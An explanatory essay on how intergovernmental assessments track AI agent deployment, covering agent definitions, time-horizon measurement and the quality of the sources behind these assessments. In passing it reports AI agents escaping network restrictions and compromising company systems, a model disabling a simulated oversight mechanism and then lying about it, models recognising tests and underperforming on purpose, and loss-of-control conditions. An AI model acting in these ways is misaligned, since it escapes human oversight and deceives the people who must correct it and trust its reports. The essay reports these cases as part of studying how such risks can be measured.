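# How intergovernmental assessments track the deployment of AI agents

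## What tracking AI agents requires and who publishes the assessments

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, with limited human direction of each step. Governments want to know whether people and organisations are using more agents, and whether they are supervising them less. The three main international assessments that bear on these questions are the International AI Safety Report (the Report) and the assessments by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). All three cover many AI subjects besides agents.

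### What an agent does

Suppose someone writes one sentence asking for running shoes under 80 euros, delivered by Friday. A chatbot can suggest shoes and shops, but the person has to do the rest. An agent with a web browser and a stored payment card can search the shops, compare prices and delivery dates, fill the basket, enter the address and pay. After each step, the software feeds the result, such as a page of prices or an error message, back to the agent's AI model. The model then produces the next step, until the order is complete or the agent stops without completing it.

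Shopping of this kind is an ordinary use of agents. The second edition of the Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists online purchases among the tasks that Manus, a popular commercial agent, can automate. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) similarly distinguishes agents, which perform tasks independently on a user's behalf, from chatbots, which respond to questions or instructions. Official definitions differ on borderline cases, especially systems in which several agents work together.

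### Why governments want to know

Bengio and colleagues rate AI agents as a heightened risk because people have less chance to step in. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but when an agent sends a wrong payment, the damage may come before anybody looks. Responsibility is also harder to assign. In its Preliminary Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) argues that institutions for overseeing static models do not fit systems that can cause loss with no identifiable human in the loop. The Panel also expects agents to bring economic and scientific gains, and links their future adoption to how much knowledge work they can do with little or no oversight.

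Tracking AI agents became more pressing between May and July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The UN Panel's brief on the case, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, notes that such failures can spread from one company or country to another, and that each will miss some of the patterns if it looks only at its own cases. This is probably the best argument for tracking agents internationally, because a national regulator can survey its own firms but will miss most of what happens elsewhere.

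In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for that brief, the Panel describes the governance challenge as moving from AI models to AI agents. This shift matters for measurement because a laboratory can test a model before release, but what an agent does also depends on the tools and permissions that each user or company later gives it.

Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed. A reliable trend line would ease the dilemma somewhat, since governments could respond to the direction of change before knowing where it would end.

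### Capability, adoption, autonomy in use and harm

People who write about the rise of agents often run these four quantities together.

Capability is what agents can do in tests. Researchers often express it as a time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The UN Panel cites a study in which this length doubled every four to seven months for certain software tasks. However, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests often seem to overstate practical usefulness because they leave out the complications of real work. Some models can also recognise a test and may score below their real ability.

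Adoption refers to how many people and organisations use agents. The UN Panel distinguishes it from access, because a firm may have an agent available through a cloud service without fitting it into its work. High upfront costs, uncertain returns and resistance to change all hinder adoption. General figures on AI use are of little help in measuring agent adoption. The Panel reports that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but that figure does not show how many of them have ever given a task to an agent.

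Autonomy in use, meaning how much an agent does in practice without human approval or correction, is the hardest quantity to observe. Permissions limit it by determining whether an agent can run code, spend money or open accounts, but users with the same permissions can supervise their agents differently. One shopper may read every order before the agent pays, while another approves them without reading, so a count of approvals would be an imperfect measure. Bengio and colleagues discuss "automation bias", the tendency to trust AI output without enough scrutiny, and the UN Panel warns that having a human reviewer at every step does not automatically improve outcomes. The Panel adds that oversight is not yet a measurable requirement with concrete expectations about when a person should intervene.

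Deployment is the actual use of AI agents by a developer, organisations or the public, as distinct from tests. Adoption and autonomy in use are both aspects of deployment.

There is an agreed vocabulary for harm. In May 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm, and an AI hazard as an event in which the system could plausibly have caused harm. Because the definition of an incident includes development, an incident can occur even if no customer has adopted the agent involved. OpenAI's agents, for example, were in training and evaluation when they broke into other systems.

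The quantities can differ. For example, a hypothetical insurance company might employ 200 claims handlers and buy an agent that reads a claim, checks the policy and prepares the payout.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: longest test task the agent completes | 1 hour | 1 hour | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Adoption: handlers who use the agent | 50 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
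| Claims the agent processes | 10,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Autonomy in use: share of these claims paid without human approval | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Harm: wrong payouts | 10 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong payouts per 1,000 claims | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In year 2, adoption triples and so do wrong payouts. A given claim is no more likely to go wrong than before, though a newspaper could truthfully report a wave of errors. In year 3, the supplier installs a much better model. The handlers keep working as they did, though someone who followed only the test results would expect a large change at the company. In year 4, capability and adoption are both flat, but management lets the agent pay small claims on its own, which is the change a regulator would most want to hear about.

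### What makes a publication a tracker

A publication can track a trend in any of these quantities if it uses the same definition each time, repeats the measurement, has a known denominator and appears soon after the data are collected.

If the definition of an agent changes between counts, the total can change even when deployment hasn't. If an industry survey counts automatic letter-writing software as an agent one year and leaves it out the next, adoption appears to fall although no firm has changed anything. The field's vocabulary changes quickly. The term "AI" has referred in turn to symbolic AI, machine learning, and generative and agentic AI, and the UN Panel calls it "a moving target". Publications also change scope. The 2026 edition of the Report covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out subjects such as privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered.

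Repeated measurement means asking a comparable population the same question at intervals. A single survey shows the level at one time but not how it is changing. Time horizons come closest to meeting this requirement because testers can run successive models on the same kind of task. However, the UN Panel notes that models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of benchmarks. Those benchmarks can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Tracking adoption and autonomy in use would require collecting data from similar firms and users every year.

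The denominator is the total amount of agent use against which a count of events must be set to give a rate. A simple identity shows why it is needed:

reported incidents = agent tasks × share of tasks that cause harm × share of harmful tasks that somebody reports

If the number of reported incidents doubles, the cause may be more use, more press interest or greater danger. The OECD observed that incidents connected with generative AI grew rapidly after November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but use and press interest were rising then too. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* instead tracks each theme's share of media coverage. Because the denominator is coverage, this share measures attention better than it measures danger.

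An accurate total of AI agent use would be hard to obtain. Developers can see the traffic on their own services, but outsiders know little about the systems AI companies use internally, and nobody has a full view of what people do with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The doubling times indicate how outdated a delayed figure can be. If time horizons double every seven months, a year-old figure is too low by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3. If they double every four months, the factor is 8. These assessments contain no comparable estimate for autonomy in use, but a company can change an agent's permissions in an afternoon.

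### First-hand data and secondary sources

How far a body can meet these requirements depends largely on where its information comes from. First-hand data are data a body collects itself, by survey, by test or through mandatory or voluntary reporting. A secondary source is a publication that reports data somebody else collected. Its writers are bound by the original definition, population and date, and they cannot extend a series that the original researchers have discontinued. Unlike a survey team, however, they can compare conflicting studies and judge how much weight each deserves.

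The UN Panel lists several kinds of first-hand data that could show how AI behaves after release: anonymised usage patterns from developers, incident reports, and outcomes that users report. It notes that developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. Providers of high-risk AI systems on the European Union market will have to report serious incidents. These reports may help measure harm, but they would not by themselves provide the total usage needed to calculate how often incidents occur.

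### Who publishes the assessments

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in the strict sense, because its member states founded it by a treaty signed in 1960 and it has a permanent secretariat. Its work on AI includes definitions, policy guidance and statistics, mainly for policymakers. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) entered its first phase in 2023, according to *AI Incidents*. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that AIM is meant to track incidents and hazards in real time and detects them in articles from international news outlets. The data come from Event Registry, which processes over 150,000 news articles a day. The OECD thus produces its own counts from facts that journalists gathered. A separate OECD expert group studies agents. An OECD post about its work, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, warns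 against confusing adoption with maturity and calls for more empirical data on how people use agents across sectors.

The UN Panel is a body of experts inside the UN system. The UN General Assembly created it in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), with 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two members may come from the same country or affiliation. The Panel must submit one report a year to the Assembly, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and may add thematic briefs. The main audience is the UN's member states, which receive the annual report at the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel published its Preliminary Report in July 2026 and plans the next annual report for May 2027.

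Two clauses in the resolution limit how the Panel can track AI agents. One excludes military AI from its scope, so the Panel does not cover armed forces' use of agents. The other gives it the task of "synthesizing and analysing existing research", which makes the Panel a secondary source by design. The Panel nevertheless describes itself in its *FAQ* as an early-warning system. These two roles are in tension, because the Panel can only synthesize research that others have already done. The *FAQ* also states that the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings.

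Governments asked for the Report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, but it has no treaty basis and no member states. It is best described as an expert report mandated by a summit, and is intergovernmental only in a loose sense. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the content, and the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has final responsibility. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. The full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, with short Key Updates between them, all addressed to policymakers. Like the UN Panel's publications, the Report synthesises existing research.

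The bodies are legally separate, but they also share people and sources. Bengio co-chairs the UN Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Report. The OECD has a nominee on the Report's advisory panel and developed the Report's scenarios for 2030. The UN Panel refers readers to the OECD's incident database. Agreement between two of the assessments may therefore come from a shared source rather than independent measurements. For example, both the Report and the UN Panel's Preliminary Report rely on outside research for the doubling time of the length of software tasks that agents can complete.

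## How the International AI Safety Report is written and what its editions say about agents

The International AI Safety Report appeared as five texts between May 2024 and February 2026: an interim report, two full editions and two Key Updates. Apart from some expert forecasts, these texts relied on existing research. The series can therefore show a trend in agent use only if someone measured it and the texts cited comparable figures each time.

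### From mandate to publication

The governments at the Bletchley Park summit wanted a common evidence base on general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task. The first result, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, appeared in May 2024. Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues published the first full edition in January 2025 under a shorter title, *International AI Safety Report*.

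Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera, listed second and third in the January 2025 edition's author list, advised Bengio during the planning phase for the 2026 edition, which ran from February to July 2025. The writing team had 33 members: two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl), three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 others. Besides reading published studies, the team worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities and with the OECD on its scenarios for 2030.

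Drafts go through two rounds of review. Outside specialists first comment on early drafts in their subject. The team then sends a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel and to a group of senior advisers. Governments and international organisations nominate the panel's members, and the senior advisers include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Civil society groups and companies, including AI developers, also review the consolidated draft.

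The writers and the chair decide how to handle the comments and, as Bengio and colleagues put it, incorporate them "where appropriate". If a government's nominee thinks a sentence about agents in customer service is too strong, the nominee can object and point to a contrary study, but the writers may keep the sentence. Bengio has final responsibility for the Report, although according to the disclaimer it does not necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor. A statement about agents in the Report is therefore the team's judgement after expert criticism, not a position that 30 governments have agreed on.

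Smaller teams write the Key Updates. The First Key Update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) came out in October 2025 with 18 named writers and covers capabilities and some of the risks that follow from them. Bengio explains in its foreword that one publication a year is not enough because significant changes can happen within months or even weeks. The Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed in November with 13 named writers and covers safeguards and risk management.

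This process is probably good at catching exaggeration, because each claim has to withstand criticism from people with different interests and expertise. It does much less to produce a time series, because no step requires the writers to return to the same study or ask the same question again, and many of the writers change between editions. At least 13 of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 edition also worked on the January 2025 edition. The 2026 edition does help with tracking, because its sections include a part on what has changed since the previous edition and another on gaps in the evidence.

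### The editions compared

In its foreword to the interim report, the British government highlighted significant gaps in knowledge about advanced AI. Later texts use the January 2025 edition as their baseline and describe how much agents have advanced since about then. The table shows that baseline as the later texts describe it.

| | First Key Update, October 2025 | Second Key Update, November 2025 | Full edition, February 2026 |
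|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an agent | General-purpose AI that acts to achieve goals over several steps, with little to no human oversight | No separate definition; describes systems that act on behalf of users | Systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight |
| Capability figure | Tasks of over 2 hours, at 50% success | None for agents | Coding tasks of about half an hour, at 80% success |
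| Starting point about a year earlier | 18 minutes, at 50% success | None | Under 10 minutes |
| Deployment | "Deployed in limited ways", for example for web search, software development and trip planning | Agents can make purchases, send emails and execute code | "Increasingly common across industries" |
| Loss of control | Models that recognise tests could make it more likely after release; most evidence comes from laboratories | No estimate of likelihood; speed and complex settings make oversight harder | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving in relevant areas |

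The definitions are similar, but October's "little to no" oversight is a stricter condition than February's "limited" oversight. A programming agent that asks its user before it deletes a file or installs software easily meets the February definition but may not meet the October one. A count of agents based on these definitions could therefore be higher in February even if no new agents had been deployed.

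The main capability figures in the October and February texts are hard to compare directly because they use different success rates. October's figure of two hours is for a 50% success rate and February's figure of half an hour is for 80%, so the drop does not mean that agents got worse. The 2026 edition also gives the figure for 50% success, which is just over two hours in one section and 2.5 hours in another.

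Each pair of figures implies a rate of growth:

doubling time = 12 months ÷ log₂(length now ÷ length a year earlier)

An increase from 18 minutes to two hours implies a doubling about every 4.4 months. An increase from ten minutes to half an hour implies a doubling about every 7.6 months, which is near the long-run average of seven months that Bengio and colleagues cite. Each rate is based on only two points, so the difference may not mean much. Still, a government extrapolating from the October figures would expect agents to handle tasks about 17 times as long after a year and a half, compared with about five times as long using the February figures.

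Short summaries of the report leave out most of this detail. The launch press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, mentions tasks that take a programmer "multiple hours". That matches the figure for a 50% success rate, but not the half-hour figure in the edition's own key developments. The Australian government's page on the October update, *First key update* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), lists as a key finding that AI systems are getting better at acting autonomously, but omits that agents did so largely in controlled environments and that their real-world deployment was limited.

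The wording on deployment also changed, from "limited" in October to "increasingly common" four months later. This doesn't establish a trend, because neither phrase comes with a number of users and both could be true of the same month. The October update does cite one figure with a clear population. In a large 2025 survey on the programming website Stack Overflow, 51% of professional developers used AI tools daily, but a majority of respondents did not use the more agentic coding systems. The 2026 edition's account of deployed agents draws on a survey of 67 agents, which counts products, not users.

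The 2026 edition keeps the January 2025 edition's distinction between active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine the people meant to control them, and passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that they no longer really control the outcome. The verdict in the table covers only the active kind, and the 2026 edition discusses part of the passive kind in its section on human autonomy. This is unfortunate for anyone tracking deployment, because passive loss of control would result from wide adoption and light supervision, regardless of how agents score in tests.

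### Agents in the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues discuss agents in many sections of the 2026 edition, but the summaries include little of this material. The report describes an agent as a model plus "scaffolding", the software that connects the model to a memory, a browser and other tools. Better scaffolding accounts for part of the progress since January 2025. Because it can make an agent more powerful without a new model, a list of model releases would miss some of the change.

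At the time of writing, agents could complete various software tasks with limited oversight, but they lost track of their progress on longer ones. A pop-up advertisement could derail a task. ChatGPT Agent could make slides from web searches, but planning and booking a trip was still too complex for agents to do reliably.

The section on reliability also covers systems in which several agents work together. In a literature review, for example, a lead agent might split up the question and give each part to a specialised agent. One agent's error can then spread to the others, and agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way. Bengio and colleagues had little evidence of such failures from deployed systems. They also note that some problems may appear only in real use, and that systematic evaluations of agent reliability remain limited and lack common standards.

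Outsiders know least about the systems that AI companies use internally. According to the 2026 edition, the leading companies have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public, and outsiders have limited knowledge of how the companies use and safeguard them. This leaves a serious gap in any account of agent deployment, because a developer can put a new agent to work on its own code and research months before customers see it. The agents that broke into other systems between May and July 2026 were also being used inside a company, OpenAI, rather than by customers.

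The section on loss of control comes closest to explaining what a tracker should record. It lists three conditions for loss of control: a system has the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. In one laboratory study, a model told to reach its goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. Such behaviour remained rudimentary, and models usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

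Three features of the deployment environment affect how dangerous an agent is. Criticality is the importance of the system the agent is connected to, such as a power grid or a bank. Access is what the agent can reach, such as the internet or cloud computers. Permissions are the actions it may take. A shopping agent with a stored payment card has wide access and some permission to spend, but criticality is low. If a grid operator put the same model in its control room, the model's test scores would not change, but it could do far more damage. An annual survey could collect data from companies on all three features, but the 2026 edition gives no figures for how they are changing.

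The evidence on human supervision is mostly descriptive. The Second Key Update reports that some developers now require users to confirm an agent's plan before it acts. The 2026 edition calls human oversight essential in some safety-critical uses, but warns that people decide slowly and tend to trust the machine. Sandboxing, or cutting an agent off from the outside world, limits the damage it can do but also keeps it from completing some tasks. Businesses therefore have a reason to loosen such limits as agents improve.

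The 2026 edition gives a figure for autonomy in one case. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used the company's models to automate 80–90% of the work of a computer intrusion, with humans stepping in only at critical decisions. The figure measures autonomy in use, but it covers a single operation and is the company's own estimate. The edition adds that nobody had yet reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world.

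### Which quantities the editions follow

Capability is the only one of the four quantities with anything like a series of measurements over time. The 2026 full edition and the First Key Update both use time horizons from the same line of research, and both compare the latest result with one from about a year earlier. Readers can reconstruct a trend from these results, but they have to check which success rate each one uses.

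The editions have good figures on the adoption of AI in general. In the United States, for example, the share of workers who use general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025, according to research that Bengio and colleagues cite. The editions have no similar figures over time for agents. The Stack Overflow survey covers a group of users at one time and the survey of 67 agents covers a set of products at another, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure a change in adoption.

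The 2026 edition mentions growth in the use of agents with reduced human oversight, but it does not specify how much oversight there was before or how much remains. It describes harm through individual cases, such as an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. These cases do not show whether agents are causing more harm per task than they did a year earlier.

The writers cannot be blamed for all of this, since they cannot cite surveys that nobody has carried out. But they could make better use of existing data. If each edition had given time horizons at both success rates and cited the same question about agentic coding tools from the latest developer survey, readers would already have the start of two data series.

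### The evaluation gap

Although capability has the best data, it can't stand in for everything else, mainly because of the evaluation gap that Bengio and colleagues describe between test results and performance in practice.

Part of the gap comes from contamination, meaning that a model may have been trained on the test questions and memorized the answers. The First Key Update cites an analysis of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real software problems, in which models reproduced up to 35% of the text word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other tests.

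Another part comes from the tasks. The tasks used to measure time horizons are well specified and do not involve tight resources, missing information or coordination between several agents. In another study, an agent wrote working code, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

The October 2025 update reports success rates that varied widely by task. The best models solved over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. In a simulated small software company, the best agents completed 30% of 175 office tasks. On open-ended web tasks such as planning trips or making purchases, the best model succeeded 12% of the time.

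Even a high success rate may not be enough to let an agent work alone. If an agent completes 80% of tasks of a certain length and its failures are independent, it will complete five in a row only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Bengio and colleagues therefore judge that 80% is probably too low for autonomous use in many professions. A firm that checks every result may still find the agent well worth using.

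Test scores are a poor guide to adoption. The October update lists trip planning among people's existing uses of agents, although it cites a test in which the best model succeeded at such tasks only 12% of the time. Users may not mind a bad itinerary because they can correct it, or they may not notice that it is bad. Hospitals, however, often need another three to five years to introduce diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings, because regulators must approve the systems and staff must learn to use them.

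Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI's model o3 sometimes wrote in its intermediate reasoning that a task might be a test. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous skills after researchers told them that a high score would restrict their deployment. If an agent behaves like this before release, its developer may give it permissions that a more accurate test would have ruled out. The time horizons are therefore best read as a measure of progress on a particular kind of task, not as an upper or lower limit on what agents do at work.

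### The evidence dilemma

Governments deciding what to do with such evidence face the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. According to Bengio and colleagues, the dilemma arises because the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while research on their effects takes longer and a major law usually takes years.

Rules based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, show a drawback of acting early. Some governments use a compute threshold to decide which models need stricter risk management. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it calculate for longer when it answers, so a model can stay below the threshold and still become more capable after training.

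Waiting has its own risks in the case of agents. Companies are choosing now which systems to connect agents to and what to let them do, and they may find it expensive to take permissions back once their work depends on them. Legal responsibility for harm caused by an agent is also unsettled. The fault may lie with the company that trained the model, the one that built the application, the one that deployed it, or the user, and it is harder to tell which when the agent is less supervised.

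Developers have tried to avoid the dilemma with if-then commitments. A company promises to apply certain safeguards if a model shows a certain dangerous capability, so it does not have to predict when the capability will arrive. Several companies include autonomous behaviour among the risks their commitments cover. But the trigger is usually a capability measured in tests, so the evaluation gap affects these commitments too, and none of them would take effect because a customer stopped reviewing an agent's work.

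The dilemma seems less severe for agent deployment than for loss of control. Nobody can yet observe how a far more capable system would behave, so the evidence on that question really is missing. Much of the evidence on adoption already exists in the records of companies that provide agents, and governments lack it mainly because companies do not have to share it. Bengio and colleagues discuss this as an information asymmetry, separately from gaps in scientific understanding. More research may close a scientific gap, but a reporting duty or a well-designed survey could do more to supply missing usage figures.

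Some tools for better records are under development. The Second Key Update describes proposals to give agents verifiable digital identities and to let users set explicit permissions, with a log of what each agent does. Such logs could show how often an agent acts without approval, a nearly direct measure of autonomy in use. Bengio and colleagues say it is too early to tell whether these proposals will work at scale, and they warn that overly broad monitoring of AI systems could become surveillance of users. That risk and companies' legitimate trade secrets are reasons to publish totals instead of individual records, but they do not justify withholding the data entirely.

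### What the narrower scope changed

Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to frontier risks, which they call "emerging risks". In his foreword, Bengio explains that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower Report would complement other assessments, including the UN Panel's. The edition does not cover privacy, copyright, bias or environmental effects as subjects of their own.

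This helped the coverage of agents in some ways, since the ability to act autonomously is among those changing fastest at the frontier. The OECD's four scenarios for 2030, which are new in this edition, differ largely in how much people would still have to do. If progress stalls, AI systems typically need detailed instructions and review. If it slows, they are like useful assistants. If it continues at its recent pace, people give high-level directions for digital work that would take a human a month. If it accelerates, AI systems pursue broad goals on their own and revise them as circumstances change. A survey could use similar levels to ask how companies work with agents today, although the OECD wrote the scenarios to describe what future systems might be able to do.

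The losses concern more ordinary agents. An agent that reads a person's email and calendar raises privacy questions even if it never malfunctions, and an agent that sorts job applications can discriminate. The 2026 edition mentions a privacy breach by an agent, but as an example of unreliable tool use. Long-running agents also consume electricity, which the edition discusses mainly as a possible limit on further progress.

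Focusing on the most capable systems also makes it easy to miss changes in how older models are used. Wide deployment usually comes after a technology has become cheap and familiar, so many of the agents that companies install will probably run on models well behind the frontier. A recruitment firm that lets a two-year-old model reject applicants, for example, has increased the autonomy of AI in use, and this may matter more to the applicants than the latest time horizon.

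## The sources behind the Report's statements on agent use

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report has numbered references, so readers can trace its claims about agents to their sources. Some of these sources are careful measurements, others are product announcements, and one is a survey that predates the change it is supposed to document.

### What the asterisk marks

In the reference list, Bengio and colleagues mark "industry-affiliated references" with an asterisk. A work gets one if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors are affiliated with such a company. The seven passages in the 2026 edition that deal specifically with agents together cite 56 different works, 20 of which have an asterisk.

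| Passage on agents | Works cited | With asterisk | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background: recent progress in agents | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Capabilities: long tasks and unexpected obstacles | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Capabilities: changes since January 2025 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Reliability: risks from agents' autonomy | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Reliability: systems of several agents | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| Reliability: changes since January 2025 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
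| Loss of control: long autonomous operation | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| All seven, counting each work once | 56 | 20 | 36 |

Companies supply much of the news about agents, while most of the analysis of risks comes from elsewhere. The passage on changes in reliability cites 12 works, seven of which have an asterisk. Those seven include company material on ChatGPT Agent and on protocols from Google and Anthropic that let agents communicate with tools and with each other. This material is reasonable evidence that a product exists, but it doesn't show how many people use it.

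The count of 20 may be slightly low. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind most current models, in a 2017 paper that seems to meet the rule but has no asterisk. More importantly, the asterisk marks only who wrote or published a work, so an academic paper built on what developers disclose about their own products doesn't have one.

### Three references for one sentence

The 2026 edition's most direct statement about deployment is that agents are "increasingly common across industries". It cites references 92, 93 and 94 for this, and marks the last two with asterisks.

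Reference 92 is *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a database of the components, uses and safety practices of agents already available. It draws on public information and correspondence with developers. The data that Bengio and colleagues use cover 67 agents and date from December 2024. Reference 93 is *The State of AI in 2025*, a survey of companies about AI by QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. Reference 94 is *Enterprise AI Development: Obstacles & Opportunities*, a 2025 survey by IBM and the polling firm Morning Consult.

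The sentence contains three claims, and each needs different evidence. The claim that agents are common needs data on the share of firms that use them. "Increasingly" needs answers to the same question at two dates, and "across industries" needs a breakdown by industry.

The index can't show what share of firms use agents, because it counts an agent with ten customers the same as one with ten million. Its timeline of releases does show a growing supply of products. It partly conflicts with the Report's statement about industries, since most of the agents specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer. The IBM survey is about development, as its title indicates, and a company can develop an agent for a year without using it.

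That leaves McKinsey's survey as the most promising source for the share of firms using agents, but Bengio and colleagues give no percentage from it, no number of respondents and no definition of an agent. They also cite the survey elsewhere for the statement that many enterprises are struggling to adopt AI successfully. Both statements can be true, but a reader who sees only the one about agent use will probably think most firms use agents.

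Together, the three references make it plausible that companies were building and selling more agents by 2025, but they only weakly support the claim that agents had become common in many industries. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the successor to reference 92, came out in the same month as the Report and lists basic questions that still have no clear answer, including which domains agents are deployed in.

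Two nearby statements have simpler problems. In the section on reliability, Bengio and colleagues write that more agents are being deployed in the real world since January 2025, but the data they cite are from December 2024. The statement is very likely true, given how many agents companies released during 2025, but this source cannot support it. In the background section, the reference for agents in customer service is a 2021 article about chatbots, which predates ChatGPT and is not about agents as the 2026 edition defines them.

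### How METR measures a time horizon

The statements about capability have a much firmer basis. Most of the figures on task length originally come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

The researchers put together 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The 66 shortest are single steps of one to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. In a nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it has to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, with a 30-fold improvement as the target.

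The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR had professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR used the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times for each task and estimated the time for the 21 tasks that had no successful attempts.

Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

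p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%. An agent's 80% horizon is typically a fifth of its 50% horizon. For an agent with that ratio and a 50% horizon of two hours, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task and a 20% chance on a ten-hour task.

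Finally, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At an 80% success rate, the doubling time was 204 days. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025.

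The 2026 edition's figure of "just over two hours" does not appear in this paper, which gives only the 110 minutes. It matches the two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page to which METR adds new models. Bengio and colleagues also write that models with a 50% success rate on 2.5-hour tasks fall below 25% on four-hour tasks, and they put the 80% horizon at 20–30 minutes. A logistic curve through the 50% and 80% points would instead give about 40% at four hours. The lower figure may come from raw results on a small number of long tasks, but Bengio and colleagues do not explain the difference.

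### The latest values

Agents' time horizons have grown quickly since the 2026 edition. In January 2026 the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time had fallen to roughly 3.6 months.

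The values have also become less precise. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks and few very long ones remained to distinguish it from a better model. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the times for long tasks are more often guesses. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its page that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. METR's November update had longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reported that capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

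The estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

The human times are another source of error. About half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed, and METR's averages leave those out. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included them and got horizons 28–47% longer. Systematic errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all the tasks look too long raises every model's horizon by a similar factor, so it has little effect on the doubling time.

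A government should trust the trend more than any single horizon. The 2026 edition's key developments give two single horizons, one of under ten minutes and one of about half an hour. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the time a task takes humans is, overall, a good guide to how hard it is for AI, but the relationship has a kink between two and 30 minutes. The half-hour figure lies at the edge of that range, and the earlier figure of under ten minutes probably lies inside it.

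### Why a horizon does not measure deployment

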